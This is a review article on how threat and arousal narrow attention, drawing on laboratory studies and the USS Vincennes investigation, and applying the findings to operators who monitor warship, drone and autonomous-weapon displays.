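# Attentional Narrowing Under Threat and the Monitoring of Weapon System Displays

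## What weapon operators watch and what narrowing means

Attentional narrowing is a reduction in the range of cues a person takes in and uses under threat or arousal. A cue is any information that could guide a decision, such as a moving figure, a tone or an altitude reading. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook published the classic account of the idea in 1959, and researchers have since looked for the effect in laboratories, in witnesses to crimes and in police officers who have fired their guns.

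Attentional narrowing matters for weapons because many people now direct them through screens. An operator watches video, a map or radar symbols, and may be the last person able to stop a strike. A child may walk into the corner of the picture, or two sensors may identify an aircraft differently. In both cases the display shows information that should lead the operator to stop the strike, but a frightened operator may not use it.

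### Two workstations

A warship's crew monitors the ship's surroundings and directs its weapons from a room called the combat information centre. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compiled by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes in detail the centre aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down the airliner. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that joins radar, computers and missile control. Aegis keeps a running record, called a track, of each object the radar detects, with an identity number, position, speed and altitude. Four flat screens, each 42 inches square, showed the tracks to the captain and his senior officers as symbols on a map, with a short line for course and speed. The crew could set a screen to cover anything from 8 to 2,048 nautical miles, draw air lanes on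 it and attach a 24-character label to a track.

The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to get it from a character read-out, a text display at the console. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the findings, wanted the navy to look into adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens so that a captain would not have to keep shifting attention between displays.

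Operators identified aircraft by another means, IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query to which equipment on an aircraft sends back a coded reply. Some reply modes are military, but any aircraft can answer in the mode that airliners use, so a civilian reply proves little. The US Navy's *Division Officer Training*, a set of teaching sheets for junior officers, warns that an aircraft that does not answer may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a faulty transponder. On the Vincennes, one IFF console picked up replies from a set distance, and the operator had to change that setting by hand as the aircraft moved. If he didn't, the console could pick up another aircraft's reply.

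Much of the rest reached the crew by ear. They talked over internal voice circuits, and on the day of the shootdown so many stations had joined the senior officers' circuit that people struggled to pass on information. Warnings to aircraft went out on two emergency radio frequencies, one military and one civilian. Aegis could also raise alerts according to preset rules, for instance when an inbound aircraft was within a set range of distances, but the recorded data contain no such alert during the engagement. Another US Navy sheet from the same course adds status boards, paper plots, televisions and logs to the list of displays, and includes an instruction for officers to weigh "all available information" before they recommend anything.

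A drone crew's ground station has fewer instruments and relies much more on video. In the older station for the Predator, an armed surveillance drone, two people sit side by side. The pilot, on the left, flies the aircraft and handles outside communications. The sensor operator, on the right, steers a swivelling camera and searches for targets. Each has an upper screen with a map, north at the top, that shows the aircraft's position and the ground the camera covers. The video is at head height, with two smaller displays below it. AIN's *General Atomics Rolls Out Improved Ground Station for Reaper* (2017) describes a newer layout with six screens. The top three give the pilot a computer-drawn view of the surroundings, and the middle one adds nose-camera imagery and flight instruments. Below them are a panel for checklists, communications and equipment status, a touchscreen map, and a spare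 screen that each user can configure. Crews at either station have to reconcile a north-up map with a camera that may point anywhere, without the sounds, motion and depth that a pilot in a cockpit has.

Some examples of what an operator would have to notice in order to stop an engagement:

| Channel | Warship | Drone ground station |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Often no picture of a distant aircraft | A person enters at the edge of the frame |
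| Map | The aircraft is inside an airline corridor | The camera is pointing at the wrong building |
| Tracks | The aircraft is climbing when an attacker would dive | A track's speed does not fit the vehicle on the video |
| IFF | The reply comes in a civilian mode | No equivalent for civilians on the ground |
| Status lines | A weapon is in automatic mode when the crew thinks it is holding fire | A fault has frozen or delayed the picture |
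| Radio and voice | A colleague suggests a commercial flight | Troops report that they have moved |

Few of these cues are conspicuous. Several exist only as text or speech, and most mean nothing until the operator compares them with something else.

### When the weapon selects the target

At both of these stations, people choose the target with help from machines. US policy, as the Mitchell Institute (2024) quotes it, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, so a weapon can count as autonomous even if someone watches it constantly.

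The supervisor's job then takes one of three forms. An operator who approves attacks sees a proposed target, and the weapon waits for consent. (Under the US definition, a weapon that must always wait for consent is not autonomous.) An operator with a veto sees the same proposal, but the weapon fires unless the operator objects in time. An operator who can abort has only until impact to stop an attack already under way. The difference matters a great deal for narrowing because if the operator freezes, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but one subject to a veto does. Supervisors may also know the scene less well than operators who found the target themselves, because searching for a target means looking at everything around it.

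This kind of supervised automation is decades old. In 1988 the USS Vincennes had two close-in guns as its last defence against missiles, and one of them was in automatic mode with "hold fire" set.

Some weapons now operate with nobody in any of these roles. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years earlier, with AI identifying the targets. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones beyond their operators' control attacked Zaporizhzhia. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and that one went off course and killed three civilians running for shelter. Closer attention to a screen could not have saved them, because no operator could have called the drone back. The human decisions that mattered were the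 earlier choices of target type and location. A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) similarly argues that the Pentagon should define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activation. Narrowing at the display is therefore a problem for one stage of the process, and only for weapons that still have someone watching a display.

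### What counts as narrowing

Threat means a perceived prospect of harm to oneself, to others or to one's standing. Yates, Klatzky and Young (1995), in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, give the example of a surgical attendant who has not noticed that a cardiac monitor is malfunctioning, and who therefore sees no threat to the patient and feels no stress. Similarly, an operator who has missed a civilian is not alarmed about the civilian. The operator's alarm comes from something else, perhaps an incoming missile or the prospect of blame, and it may draw attention away from the civilian.

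Arousal is bodily and mental activation, which researchers track through heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size. Exercise and excitement raise it too, so a fast pulse is weak evidence of fear. Anxiety is either the apprehension that threat can produce (state anxiety) or a lasting tendency towards it (trait anxiety). A drone pilot on a different continent from the target faces no bodily danger but can still fear for the troops on the ground or for their own career.

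"Peripheral" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A cue can be peripheral in space, meaning far from where the eyes point, or peripheral in priority, meaning unimportant to the task as the person currently sees it. A figure at the edge of a video frame is peripheral in space if the operator is looking at the centre, and it may be peripheral in priority as well. The captain of the Vincennes kept his large screen on the Iranian gunboats he was fighting. The airliner's altitude was available on his own read-out, which was close to him, but he didn't usually use it because he trusted his operators to read theirs. The altitude was therefore peripheral in priority although it was near him. Moving a cue to the middle of the screen may help operators who miss it because they are looking elsewhere, but may do nothing when they miss it because they consider it unimportant.

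Operators also miss or misuse cues for reasons other than threat, most obviously workload. A calm person with too many tasks will drop some of them, and in combat the tasks and the danger tend to arrive together. While the airliner approached, the Vincennes's captain also had to think about a gun battle, a jammed gun, a helicopter that had come under fire and two other warships. Nobody can now say how much each of these distracted him, or how much fear added. An experimenter can separate the effects of workload and threat by holding the task constant and changing only the threat.

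Time pressure can produce something that looks much like narrowing. In a 1986 experiment by Rothstein, described by Yates and colleagues, students predicted a quantity from the heights of two bars. After training, half of them had to answer within six seconds, and these students weighted the two bars more unequally than before. They faced no threat beyond missing a deadline, so uneven use of cues is not by itself a sign of fear.

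Long, uneventful watches cause nearly the opposite kind of miss. Arousal is low and attention drifts, so the operator may overlook something at the centre of the screen. Extra stimulation could help a bored operator but make things worse for a frightened one.

The hardest case to identify is an operator who sees a cue but explains it away. The US Department of Defense investigators, who drew on a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, used the phrase "scenario fulfillment" for an unconscious effort to make the evidence fit a story already in mind. They listed it alongside stress and "task fixation", and said only that such factors may have played a major part. They were right to be cautious, because the ship's tapes recorded sensor data but not the console actions of the captain and his two chief advisers, so it is impossible to tell from the record which displays they consulted. Missing a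 cue and dismissing it lead to the same missile launch but call for different remedies. A louder alert may reach an operator who has not noticed the cue, but one who has seen and disbelieved it needs a reason to doubt the story.

### The 2026 dispute over human oversight

On 2 October 2026, two writers published opposing views on the value of human decision-makers. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, begins with his own mistake. In August 2009, his US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos grants that an AI system that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome. He still wants machines to inform lethal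 decisions but never make them, at least in close ground combat, because he believes software matches patterns and cannot judge what a child crouching by the roadside is doing.

His story supports his argument less well than he suggests, because the human judgment in it failed. It also isn't a clear case of narrowing. The story involves both exhaustion and danger, but by his account every input agreed, and he mentions no conflicting cue that he overlooked.

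Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that keeping a person in the loop does not remove the dangers. His lead example is a US plan to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran, based on a false report that an analyst had produced with AI. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. Keating blames automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and ignore problems it has not flagged. He also cites reporting that Israeli personnel often rubber-stamped the choices of Lavender, a targeting system with an error rate of up to 10%. Another of his examples is the US strike that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran, probably because of outdated data. These cases involve misplaced trust and bad inputs, with no obvious role for fear. If the data behind a target are outdated, the approver's screen may show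 no sign of the problem.

Others had raised similar doubts. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to secure control. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, wants mandatory human verification of lethal actions, but lists stress and compressed timelines among the things that make human decisions less reliable. Heller (2023) had already objected that critics of autonomous weapons assume that soldiers perceive the world accurately and reason well about it.

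Both October positions depend in part on what a person under pressure can notice. Ramos's position requires a soldier who notices context that software misses. Keating's is stronger the more of that context frightened supervisors miss. Neither writer offers measurements of how much they miss.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Laboratory experiments allow the cleanest comparisons but involve the mildest threats. Yates and colleagues point out that researchers are not allowed to put volunteers in real danger, and that informed consent removes most of the surprise. Someone who stands to lose a 50-cent bonus may not think like a parent choosing treatment for a dying child. In 1995, Yates and colleagues judged it impossible to say whether the laboratory findings carried over to severe stress, and they recommended supplementing experiments by analyzing real incidents and using simulations. Real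 incidents involve real fear, but the records are incomplete. Witnesses and police officers can describe what they noticed under threat, but someone who doesn't report a sound may have heard it and forgotten.

Simulations of a warship's combat information centre come closest to the equipment itself. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) set out to identify the decisions that anti-air officers on an Aegis cruiser make and the cues they need. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) tested experienced officers in intense peacekeeping scenarios near a coast and found that the existing systems served them poorly. The officers were not in danger, and the systems they used left the choice of target to people.

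Almost no published experiments have had operators monitor an autonomous weapon's display while under threat. A useful experiment would vary the threat while keeping the number of tracks constant, and would include a cue that should prompt the operator to abort the attack. It would also have to record where operators looked and whether they pressed the abort button, because button presses alone cannot distinguish operators who missed the cue from those who saw it and continued.

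## How arousal reduces the range of cues people use

In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson reported that how quickly mice learned to tell two boxes apart depended on the strength of the electric shock they got for a wrong choice. Later psychologists generalized this finding into the Yerkes-Dodson law. It holds that as arousal rises, performance improves to a peak and then declines, and that the peak comes at a lower level of arousal for complicated tasks than for simple ones. The law describes this inverted-U curve but does not explain it. Psychologists have widely used Easterbrook's theory to explain the curve, as Hanoch and Vitouch (2004) point out in *When less is more*.

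### Easterbrook's argument

In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, Easterbrook (1959) argued that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues that guide what an animal or person does. He based this argument on a review of about sixty earlier studies of hungry rats, telegraphers, copy typists and people tracking moving targets. He used "peripheral" to describe cues that are only occasionally or partially relevant, so his theory is about cues that are low in priority, whether or not they are at the edge of vision. One of his measures, for example, was how far a copy typist reads ahead of the letter being typed, which shows how much of the text the typist is using at once.

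Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, explains how the theory predicts the inverted U. At low arousal people are unselective, so they use irrelevant cues along with relevant ones. As arousal rises, the range of cues shrinks and people tend to lose the irrelevant ones first, which improves performance. Once those are gone, further narrowing removes relevant cues and performance falls. A simple task needs fewer cues than a complex one, so the range can narrow further before performance falls.

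In an invented example, a ship's officer has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is attacking. Four of the ten available cues are relevant: whether the aircraft is climbing, its speed, its IFF reply, and its distance from the nearest airline corridor. The other six, such as talk about a jammed gun, are irrelevant. Suppose the officer divides attention equally among the cues in use and drops the irrelevant ones first. A crude performance score is the share of attention that goes to relevant cues, multiplied by the share of relevant cues in use.

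| Cues in use | Attention on relevant cues | Relevant cues in use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4 of 4 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

As arousal increases, the officer's performance on the harder decision rises from 0.40 to 1.00 and then falls to 0.50. A simpler question, whether the aircraft is within missile range, requires only two of the ten cues. The same officer's scores on that question are 0.20, 0.50 and 1.00, so they are still improving at a level of arousal that impairs the harder decision.

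Any improvement depends entirely on the order in which cues disappear. If arousal removed cues at random, the average scores for the four-cue task would be 0.40, 0.20 and 0.13, with no improvement at any stage. The officer can rank cues only by how relevant they seem, so an officer who is already convinced that the aircraft is hostile may regard the airline corridor as irrelevant and drop it early, before arousal is high enough to do any other harm.

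### The early experiments

Easterbrook drew on a 1952 experiment by Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin, which Kahneman describes. Participants continuously tracked a target while watching for occasional signals at the edge of their vision. When the experimenters raised the pay for both tasks, participants got better at the tracking and worse at catching the signals. Bursill reported a similar pattern in 1958 when he raised arousal by having people work in extreme heat and humidity. Callaway found that atropine, which lowers arousal, tended to help people register peripheral cues, and that amphetamine had the opposite effect.

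The variety is useful because money, heat and amphetamine have little in common except that they raise arousal. However, none of them is a threat, except perhaps the heat, which is uncomfortable. These experiments also do not show that the participants' eyesight got worse. Bursill found no loss of peripheral signals when he emphasised the peripheral task, and G. R. J. Hockey later attributed a similar loss under noise to how rarely the peripheral signals appeared.

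Cornsweet's 1969 experiment involved an actual threat, and its result is the most encouraging for designers of warnings. A cue at the edge of vision gave advance notice of a signal in the centre. Participants used this cue better when the central signal was associated with an electric shock than when it was not. The cue was peripheral in space but high in priority because it helped them deal with the shock they feared. A civilian at the edge of a video frame differs from this cue because seeing the civilian does not protect the operator.

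In a 1971 experiment, *Interaction of Arousal and Task Difficulty upon Perceptual Restriction*, participants worked on a central task while estimating how many black dots, from one to eight, surrounded it. Half of them had one hand in ice water. Compared with the other participants, the ice-water group was worse at estimating the dots when the central task was fairly easy, as Easterbrook would have expected, but better when it was extremely hard. Perhaps people under stress gave up on a hopeless central task sooner and had attention to spare. Because the same stress reduced attention to the surroundings in one case and increased it in the other, predicting what an operator will miss under stress also requires knowing how hard the main task is.

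### Kahneman's objections

Kahneman accepted that high arousal narrows attention but rejected Easterbrook's use of narrowing to explain the whole inverted U between arousal and performance. Easterbrook's account implies that drowsy people do badly because they take in too many cues, which seems unlikely. Sleep-deprived people can do almost any task at a normal level if they are motivated enough, and they improve dramatically when experimenters tell them how well they are doing. Kahneman concluded that they fail because they never properly take up the task or don't notice that they are doing it badly. On this account, narrowing explains only the fall in performance at high arousal, and the earlier rise comes from effort.

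Kahneman also objected that very aroused people are easily distracted, whereas Easterbrook's theory implies that they concentrate best. To explain this, he used a distinction that Wachtel had drawn in 1967. If attention is like a beam of light, the width of the beam is separate from how much it moves around. High arousal could narrow the beam and also make it move around more. Kahneman thought the evidence for narrowing was fairly good, while the evidence for increased movement was mostly clinical observation.

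Broadbent also found evidence that aroused people select the wrong cues. He briefly showed people two words, one in heavy print and one much fainter. Loud noise made them slightly better at identifying the heavy word, but significantly worse at identifying the faint one when that was their task. In another experiment, he showed people a mixture of red and white digits. Noise hurt their performance when they had to report only one colour, but helped slightly when they could report any digit. These results undermine the assumption that aroused people drop irrelevant cues first. People have to tell which cues are irrelevant before they can drop them, and noise makes this harder when the distinction is fine.

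Other results supported Easterbrook. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and several experimenters found that they were better at ignoring the word in loud noise. But stimulant drugs did not have the same effect, so Houston and Jones suspected that the effort of shutting out the noise had simply put participants in the habit of shutting things out. Kahneman concluded that researchers should attribute a change to arousal only when several different ways of raising arousal produce it. By that standard, much of the research on noise is weaker evidence about fear than it appears to be.

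Broadbent also found that in long watch-keeping tasks under noise, people reported moderate confidence in their detections less often and were more often very sure or very unsure. If weapon operators do the same under threat, an instruction to hold fire when in doubt may lead them to abort less often than expected, because they will less often feel mild doubt.

### Arousal-biased competition

People missed Broadbent's faint word even though it was relevant. Mather and Sutherland (2011), in *Arousal-Biased Competition in Perception and Memory*, offered a theory that accounts for this kind of result. It builds on the idea that objects in view compete for representation in the brain, so a stronger response to one means a weaker response to the others. An object can gain an advantage by being conspicuous or by being relevant to the person's task. Arousal increases any existing advantage, so the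 brain responds even more strongly to high-priority objects and even more weakly to low-priority ones.

In an invented example, a flashing symbol and a line of text compete for an operator's attention with strengths of 6 and 4, and each gets a proportional share, 60% and 40%. Suppose arousal squares both strengths, to 36 and 16. The shares become 69% and 31%, so the text loses nearly a quarter of its share although the text itself hasn't changed. But if the operator knows that the text matters, and this knowledge raises its strength from 4 to 9, the text starts with 60% and the same arousal increases its share to 69%.

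Easterbrook's theory uses relevance to predict which cues people will stop using when aroused. In Mather and Sutherland's account, this also depends on how conspicuous each cue is, so a conspicuous but irrelevant object can draw attention away from a faint cue that matters. Most of the cues that should stop an engagement are faint. The altitude read-out on the Vincennes, for example, competed for attention with the symbols on the large screens.

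Lee, Itti and Mather tested the theory in *Evidence for Arousal-Biased Competition in Perceptual Learning* (2012). Participants searched an array of lines for the one with a different tilt, which was always 55°. For some participants the other lines were at 80°, so the target stood out, and for others they were at 50°, so it hardly did. Each person completed one session with unpleasant, arousing pictures before the searches and one without such pictures. Occasionally they also chose the target's exact tilt from five options, which showed how well they had learned it. *Current research and emerging directions in emotion-cognition interactions*, an overview of the field, explains that a line that differs strongly from its neighbours should win the competition, while similar lines suppress each other.

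The arousing pictures improved learning of the target when it stood out and impaired learning when it did not. Easterbrook's theory has difficulty explaining this, because the target was equally relevant in both displays and was the only thing people had to find. However, the experiment measured how well people learned an angle over many trials, which is quite different from noticing an unexpected figure once. All the arousing pictures were also unpleasant, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of arousal from those of negative emotion.

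*Encoding of goal-relevant stimuli is strengthened by emotional arousal in memory* (2015) supports only half of the theory. Participants saw a set of objects, two of them marked as important, and then a stimulus that conditioning had made emotionally arousing. Arousal improved their memory for the marked objects but did not worsen their memory for the rest. When participants had to remember every object, arousal improved memory for all of them, though more for the marked ones. This resembles Bursill's finding that emphasising the peripheral task removed the loss. The effect of arousal, at least when it is mild, seems to depend largely on what people believe they are supposed to attend to. A supervisor whose instructions treat signs of civilians as part of the main task may therefore be less likely to miss them than one who has learned to check for civilians as an afterthought.

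### Arousal without threat

A drone crew following a fast vehicle may be excited without being afraid. If arousal alone can narrow attention, this excitement could make these remote operators miss cues, but if narrowing requires a threat, they are at risk only when they are also afraid.

van Steenbergen, Band and Hommel (2011), in *Threat but not arousal narrows attention*, tried to separate the two with eleven students at Leiden University. Each trial began with a photograph shown for half a second. The photographs were unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, and earlier viewers had rated the unpleasant and pleasant ones as about equally arousing. Between 2.2 and 3.2 seconds after the photograph appeared, a small cross came up to the left or right of centre. In some blocks the students had to look at the cross, and in others they had to look at the mirror-image position on the opposite side. Looking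 away takes longer, because a sudden object attracts the eyes and the person has to resist it. The researchers treated the extra time as a measure of attention. A smaller delay meant that the cross had less pull, and so that attention was more selective.

| Measure | Unpleasant | Neutral | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 4.25 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| Time to look at the cross (ms) | 196 | 185 | 189 |
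| Time to look away from it (ms) | 257 | 260 | 265 |
| Extra time for looking away (ms) | 61 | 75 | 76 |

Pupils widened after both kinds of emotional picture, which indicates arousal, but the delay shrank only after the unpleasant ones. Among the emotional trials, eye movements did not differ between those with strong and weak pupil dilation. The researchers concluded that arousal may be necessary for narrowing but is not sufficient. They also pointed out that Easterbrook wrote about a drive to withdraw, not arousal in general, although the hungry rats in his review were presumably driven towards food.

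The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The experiment had only eleven participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of arousal. Pupils also widened slightly less after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones, and the widening after pleasant pictures was statistically marginal, so the two kinds of picture may not have been equally arousing. Most of the 14-millisecond reduction came from students looking at the cross 11 milliseconds more slowly, and they looked away hardly any faster. van Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that processes other than better control may have played a part. Unpleasant pictures might just slow people down. A photograph on a laboratory screen also cannot harm the viewer, so the "threat" in the title is much milder than an incoming missile.

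Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, replied that arousal can narrow attention without any emotion. In their laboratory's experiments, a cue affected when participants expected a display to appear, and the researchers took this expectancy to change how alert the brain was. They used a model in which each object on the screen has an attentional weight, and objects with more weight are more likely to be processed. In the high-arousal condition, participants gave targets more weight and separated them better from distractors, but the number of items they could hold in visual short-term memory tended to fall. This is close to what Easterbrook described. However, the commentary gives no bodily measure to confirm that arousal had changed, and participants who knew when a display was coming may just have been better prepared for it.

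To explain the Leiden result, Sørensen and Barratt proposed that threat has an effect beyond arousal. The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in judging danger, can trigger bodily arousal, including wider pupils, and make the cortex more alert in general. It may also send the visual areas a signal that gives extra weight to a threatening object. A pleasant picture could then widen the pupils without producing that signal. Sørensen and Barratt also mention a 1964 study by McNamara and Fisch, in which threat tended to affect performance more than the prospect of a cash reward did.

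Easterbrook thought that performance eventually falls because very aroused people stop using relevant cues. Sørensen and Barratt suggest instead that once the targets have as much weight as they can get, extra arousal can only add weight to the distractors. Removing clutter from a screen should therefore help a very frightened operator a good deal if Sørensen and Barratt are right, but much less if Easterbrook is, because on his account the operator has already stopped using the clutter.

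### Later evidence

Later experiments point to a larger role for arousal than the Leiden group gave it, but they measure a slightly different effect. *Emotion Induced Blindness Is More Sensitive to Changes in Arousal* (2017) examines how people miss a target that comes just after an emotional picture in a rapid stream of images. More arousing pictures caused more misses when pleasantness was held constant, and both pleasant and unpleasant pictures caused more misses than neutral ones when arousal was held constant. So even pictures that aren't threatening can make people miss a target. But the picture itself was the distraction, so participants may have missed the target because they were still processing the picture, not because they could use fewer cues in general.

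Some researchers believe that this sort of capture explains much of what looks like narrowing. Their argument, as the 2024 review *Myths of trauma memory* describes it, is that a horrific sight may both draw attention and cause the emotion, in which case the emotion did not cause the narrowing. This is plausible for a missile track or a gun. It cannot explain Bursill's results, because people under heat stress have no alarming object to look at, and it fits the line-search experiment poorly, because the pictures came before the search. Capture and narrowing from arousal probably both occur, and in an engagement they would work together. The more recent attentional control theory treats the pull of alarming objects as a central effect of anxiety.

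*The effect of emotional arousal on visual attentional performance* (Zsidó, 2023) reviews 46 experiments from 32 articles and argues that researchers often confuse arousal with how pleasant or unpleasant a stimulus is. Zsidó found that arousing stimuli draw and hold attention when they are part of the task and impair performance when they are irrelevant. But when the emotional material came before the task or stayed in view for longer, arousal tended to improve performance. He did not calculate how large the effects were because the tasks differed too much to combine.

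An inbound missile on a warship's screen is part of the task and stays in view, so the closest case Zsidó covers is an arousing stimulus that holds attention because people have to deal with it. That would help the crew track the missile. None of the 46 experiments was designed to test whether they would also notice an airliner climbing nearby.

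## How anxiety shifts attention from goals to salient and threatening stimuli

An operator who stops checking altitudes during an attack may be using fewer cues, as Easterbrook thought, or may be unable to stop looking at the missile. Attentional control theory mainly addresses the second possibility. Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues (2007) proposed it in *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* to explain how anxiety affects performance on demanding mental tasks. They relied mostly on short laboratory tasks and comparisons between people with high and low trait anxiety, so the theory applies better to people who are prone to anxiety than to people who are frightened.

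### Goal-directed and stimulus-driven attention

The theory uses the distinction between goal-directed and stimulus-driven attention that the neuroscientists Corbetta and Shulman drew in 2002. Goal-directed attention follows a person's task, knowledge and expectations, as when an officer keeps rereading an aircraft's altitude because it might start to climb. Stimulus-driven attention goes to whatever is conspicuous, such as a symbol that begins to flash. Eysenck and colleagues proposed that anxiety weakens goal-directed attention and strengthens stimulus-driven attention. People become anxious when something threatens a goal, and then look for the source of the threat and think about what to do. The source may be something on the screen or a thought, such as the worry that they have misidentified the aircraft.

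Eysenck and colleagues expected anxious people to lose control of their attention even with nothing threatening in view. They argued that when someone senses danger but doesn't know where it will come from, the best strategy is to spread attention widely, because concentrating on one place is risky. This is nearly the opposite of Easterbrook's claim that aroused people use fewer cues.

They predicted that anxiety would mainly impair inhibition and shifting. Inhibition means resisting distractions and habitual responses, which an operator must do to keep watching a doorway while an unrelated message blinks. Shifting means moving attention between tasks as needed, for example from the video to the map and back. They expected a weaker effect on updating, which means keeping track of changing information in memory.

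The theory also distinguishes effectiveness from efficiency. Effectiveness is how well a person does a task, which researchers usually measure by accuracy. Efficiency is how well they do it relative to the effort they put in. Anxious people can often maintain their accuracy by trying harder, so the theory predicts that anxiety will harm efficiency more than effectiveness.

Suppose an operator has 100 units of attention and checking a group of tracks takes 60. If worry takes up 30, the operator can still check every track, but has 10 units to spare instead of 40. If more aircraft appear and the task takes 80, a calm operator copes, while the worried one is 10 units short and starts to miss tracks. A test with fewer aircraft would have found no difference in their performance.

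This makes the theory hard to refute. If anxious people do worse, that supports it, and if they do just as well, researchers can say the anxious people tried harder. Testing that explanation requires a separate measure of effort.

### The 2023 revision

Brain activity might provide such a measure. In *A neurocognitive account of attentional control theory*, Eysenck, Moser and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the theory around three brain networks. The fronto-parietal network supports goal-directed attention. The default mode network is active when people think about themselves, including when they worry. The cingulo-opercular network responds to errors and conflicts by signalling that the task needs more control.

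Activity in the default mode network normally falls as the fronto-parietal network becomes busier. According to the revised theory, worry may keep the default mode network active in people with high trait anxiety and interfere with the fronto-parietal network, so that the cingulo-opercular network has to compensate. An anxious person could therefore perform normally while their brain relied more on late corrections. Parts of this sequence are still unconfirmed, according to the same revision, and anxious people do not always show more fronto-parietal activity than others.

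In 2023, Eysenck and colleagues also withdrew support for part of the original theory. The 2007 version linked stimulus-driven attention to a set of brain regions called the ventral attention network, and implied that anxiety makes this network more influential. They found little evidence for that. Anxious people may still be more distractible behaviorally, but the original explanation for it now looks doubtful.

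### Trait anxiety and looking away

Much of the evidence comes from the antisaccade task, the look-away task that the Leiden group also used. In attentional control theory, looking away is a test of inhibition.

In *Inhibitory attentional control in anxiety*, Basanovic, Notebaert and colleagues (2018) screened 644 students with a questionnaire and recruited from the top and bottom thirds for trait anxiety. They analysed results from 23 high scorers and 20 low scorers. In each trial, participants memorised a row of six digits, either all different or all the same. A happy, neutral or angry face then appeared for 600 milliseconds, well to the left or right of centre, and participants looked towards or away from it as instructed. Finally, they said whether a certain digit had been in the row.

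Averaged over the kinds of face and digit row, the results were:

| Measure | Low trait anxiety | High trait anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the face (ms) | 172 | 162 |
| Time to look away from it (ms) | 248 | 266 |
| Extra time for looking away (ms) | 76 | 105 |

Looking away from the face rather than at it added about 28 milliseconds more for the anxious group than for the other group. The anxious students looked away more slowly and looked at the face slightly faster, as expected if conspicuous things attract them more strongly. Both groups looked the wrong way in about 15% of the trials that required looking away, with no reliable difference. The anxious students were therefore less efficient but no less effective. *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness* (2009), an earlier pair of experiments, found the same pattern of slower looks and equal errors.

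Other parts of the theory had less support. Angry faces did not widen the gap in Basanovic's experiment, although threatening cues had done so in 2009. *Biased Saccadic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Anxiety* found that trait anxiety did not affect how quickly people correctly looked away from threat, and suggested that the anxious participants might have compensated with extra effort. The anxious group's eyes moved at a lower peak speed in response to threat, which is some evidence of extra effort, though rather indirect.

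The theory's prediction about harder tasks has also had mixed results. *Affective attention under cognitive load* (2013) tested 84 people and found that the extra time they needed to look away rose with trait anxiety only when they had a demanding second task. The correlation was 0.24, so trait anxiety accounted for about 6% of the differences between people. Basanovic and colleagues found no such pattern. Remembering six different digits reduced the extra time from 95 to 87 milliseconds overall, and by about as much for anxious students as for the others. Perhaps six digits were too few to use up anyone's spare capacity.

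A delay of 28 milliseconds would rarely matter to an operator who has several seconds to object to a strike. It might matter if it recurred with every distraction over a long engagement, but none of these experiments tested that. They also provide little evidence about fear, because no participant was in danger. In the Leiden experiment, unpleasant photographs reduced the extra time participants took to look away. A lasting tendency to be anxious and a brief unpleasant experience seem to affect this measure in opposite directions, so studies of anxious students are not a sound basis for predicting what a frightened operator will do.

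### Waiting for an electric shock

Researchers can make calm volunteers anxious by telling them they might get an electric shock at any moment. The shocks are rare and don't depend on how well the volunteers perform. Threatening periods usually alternate with safe ones, so the researchers can compare each person's performance in the two conditions. Differences in temperament between people therefore can't explain why someone does worse under threat.

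Robinson, Vytal and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, reviewed the experiments that used this method. They concluded that people with high trait anxiety or an anxiety disorder generally have poorer control of attention, but that people waiting for a shock do not. If anything, the threat of shock seemed to improve control, which they suggested might be due to the kind of narrowing Easterbrook described.

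The results varied, especially on the Stroop test of naming ink colours. Threat of shock improved performance in some experiments and had no effect or impaired it in others. Choi and colleagues used a similar task, asking volunteers to say whether a picture showed a house or a larger building while ignoring a word printed on it. The threat impaired performance when the word and the picture disagreed. The same laboratory then found that threat improved performance on the standard Stroop test.

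Robinson and colleagues suspect that the picture task was so easy that people had attention to spare for the distracting word. In the safe condition, volunteers took about 740 milliseconds in the picture task and made errors on 3% of trials when word and picture matched, compared with 960 milliseconds and 14% in the standard test. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results were known, and the two experiments also differed in other ways.

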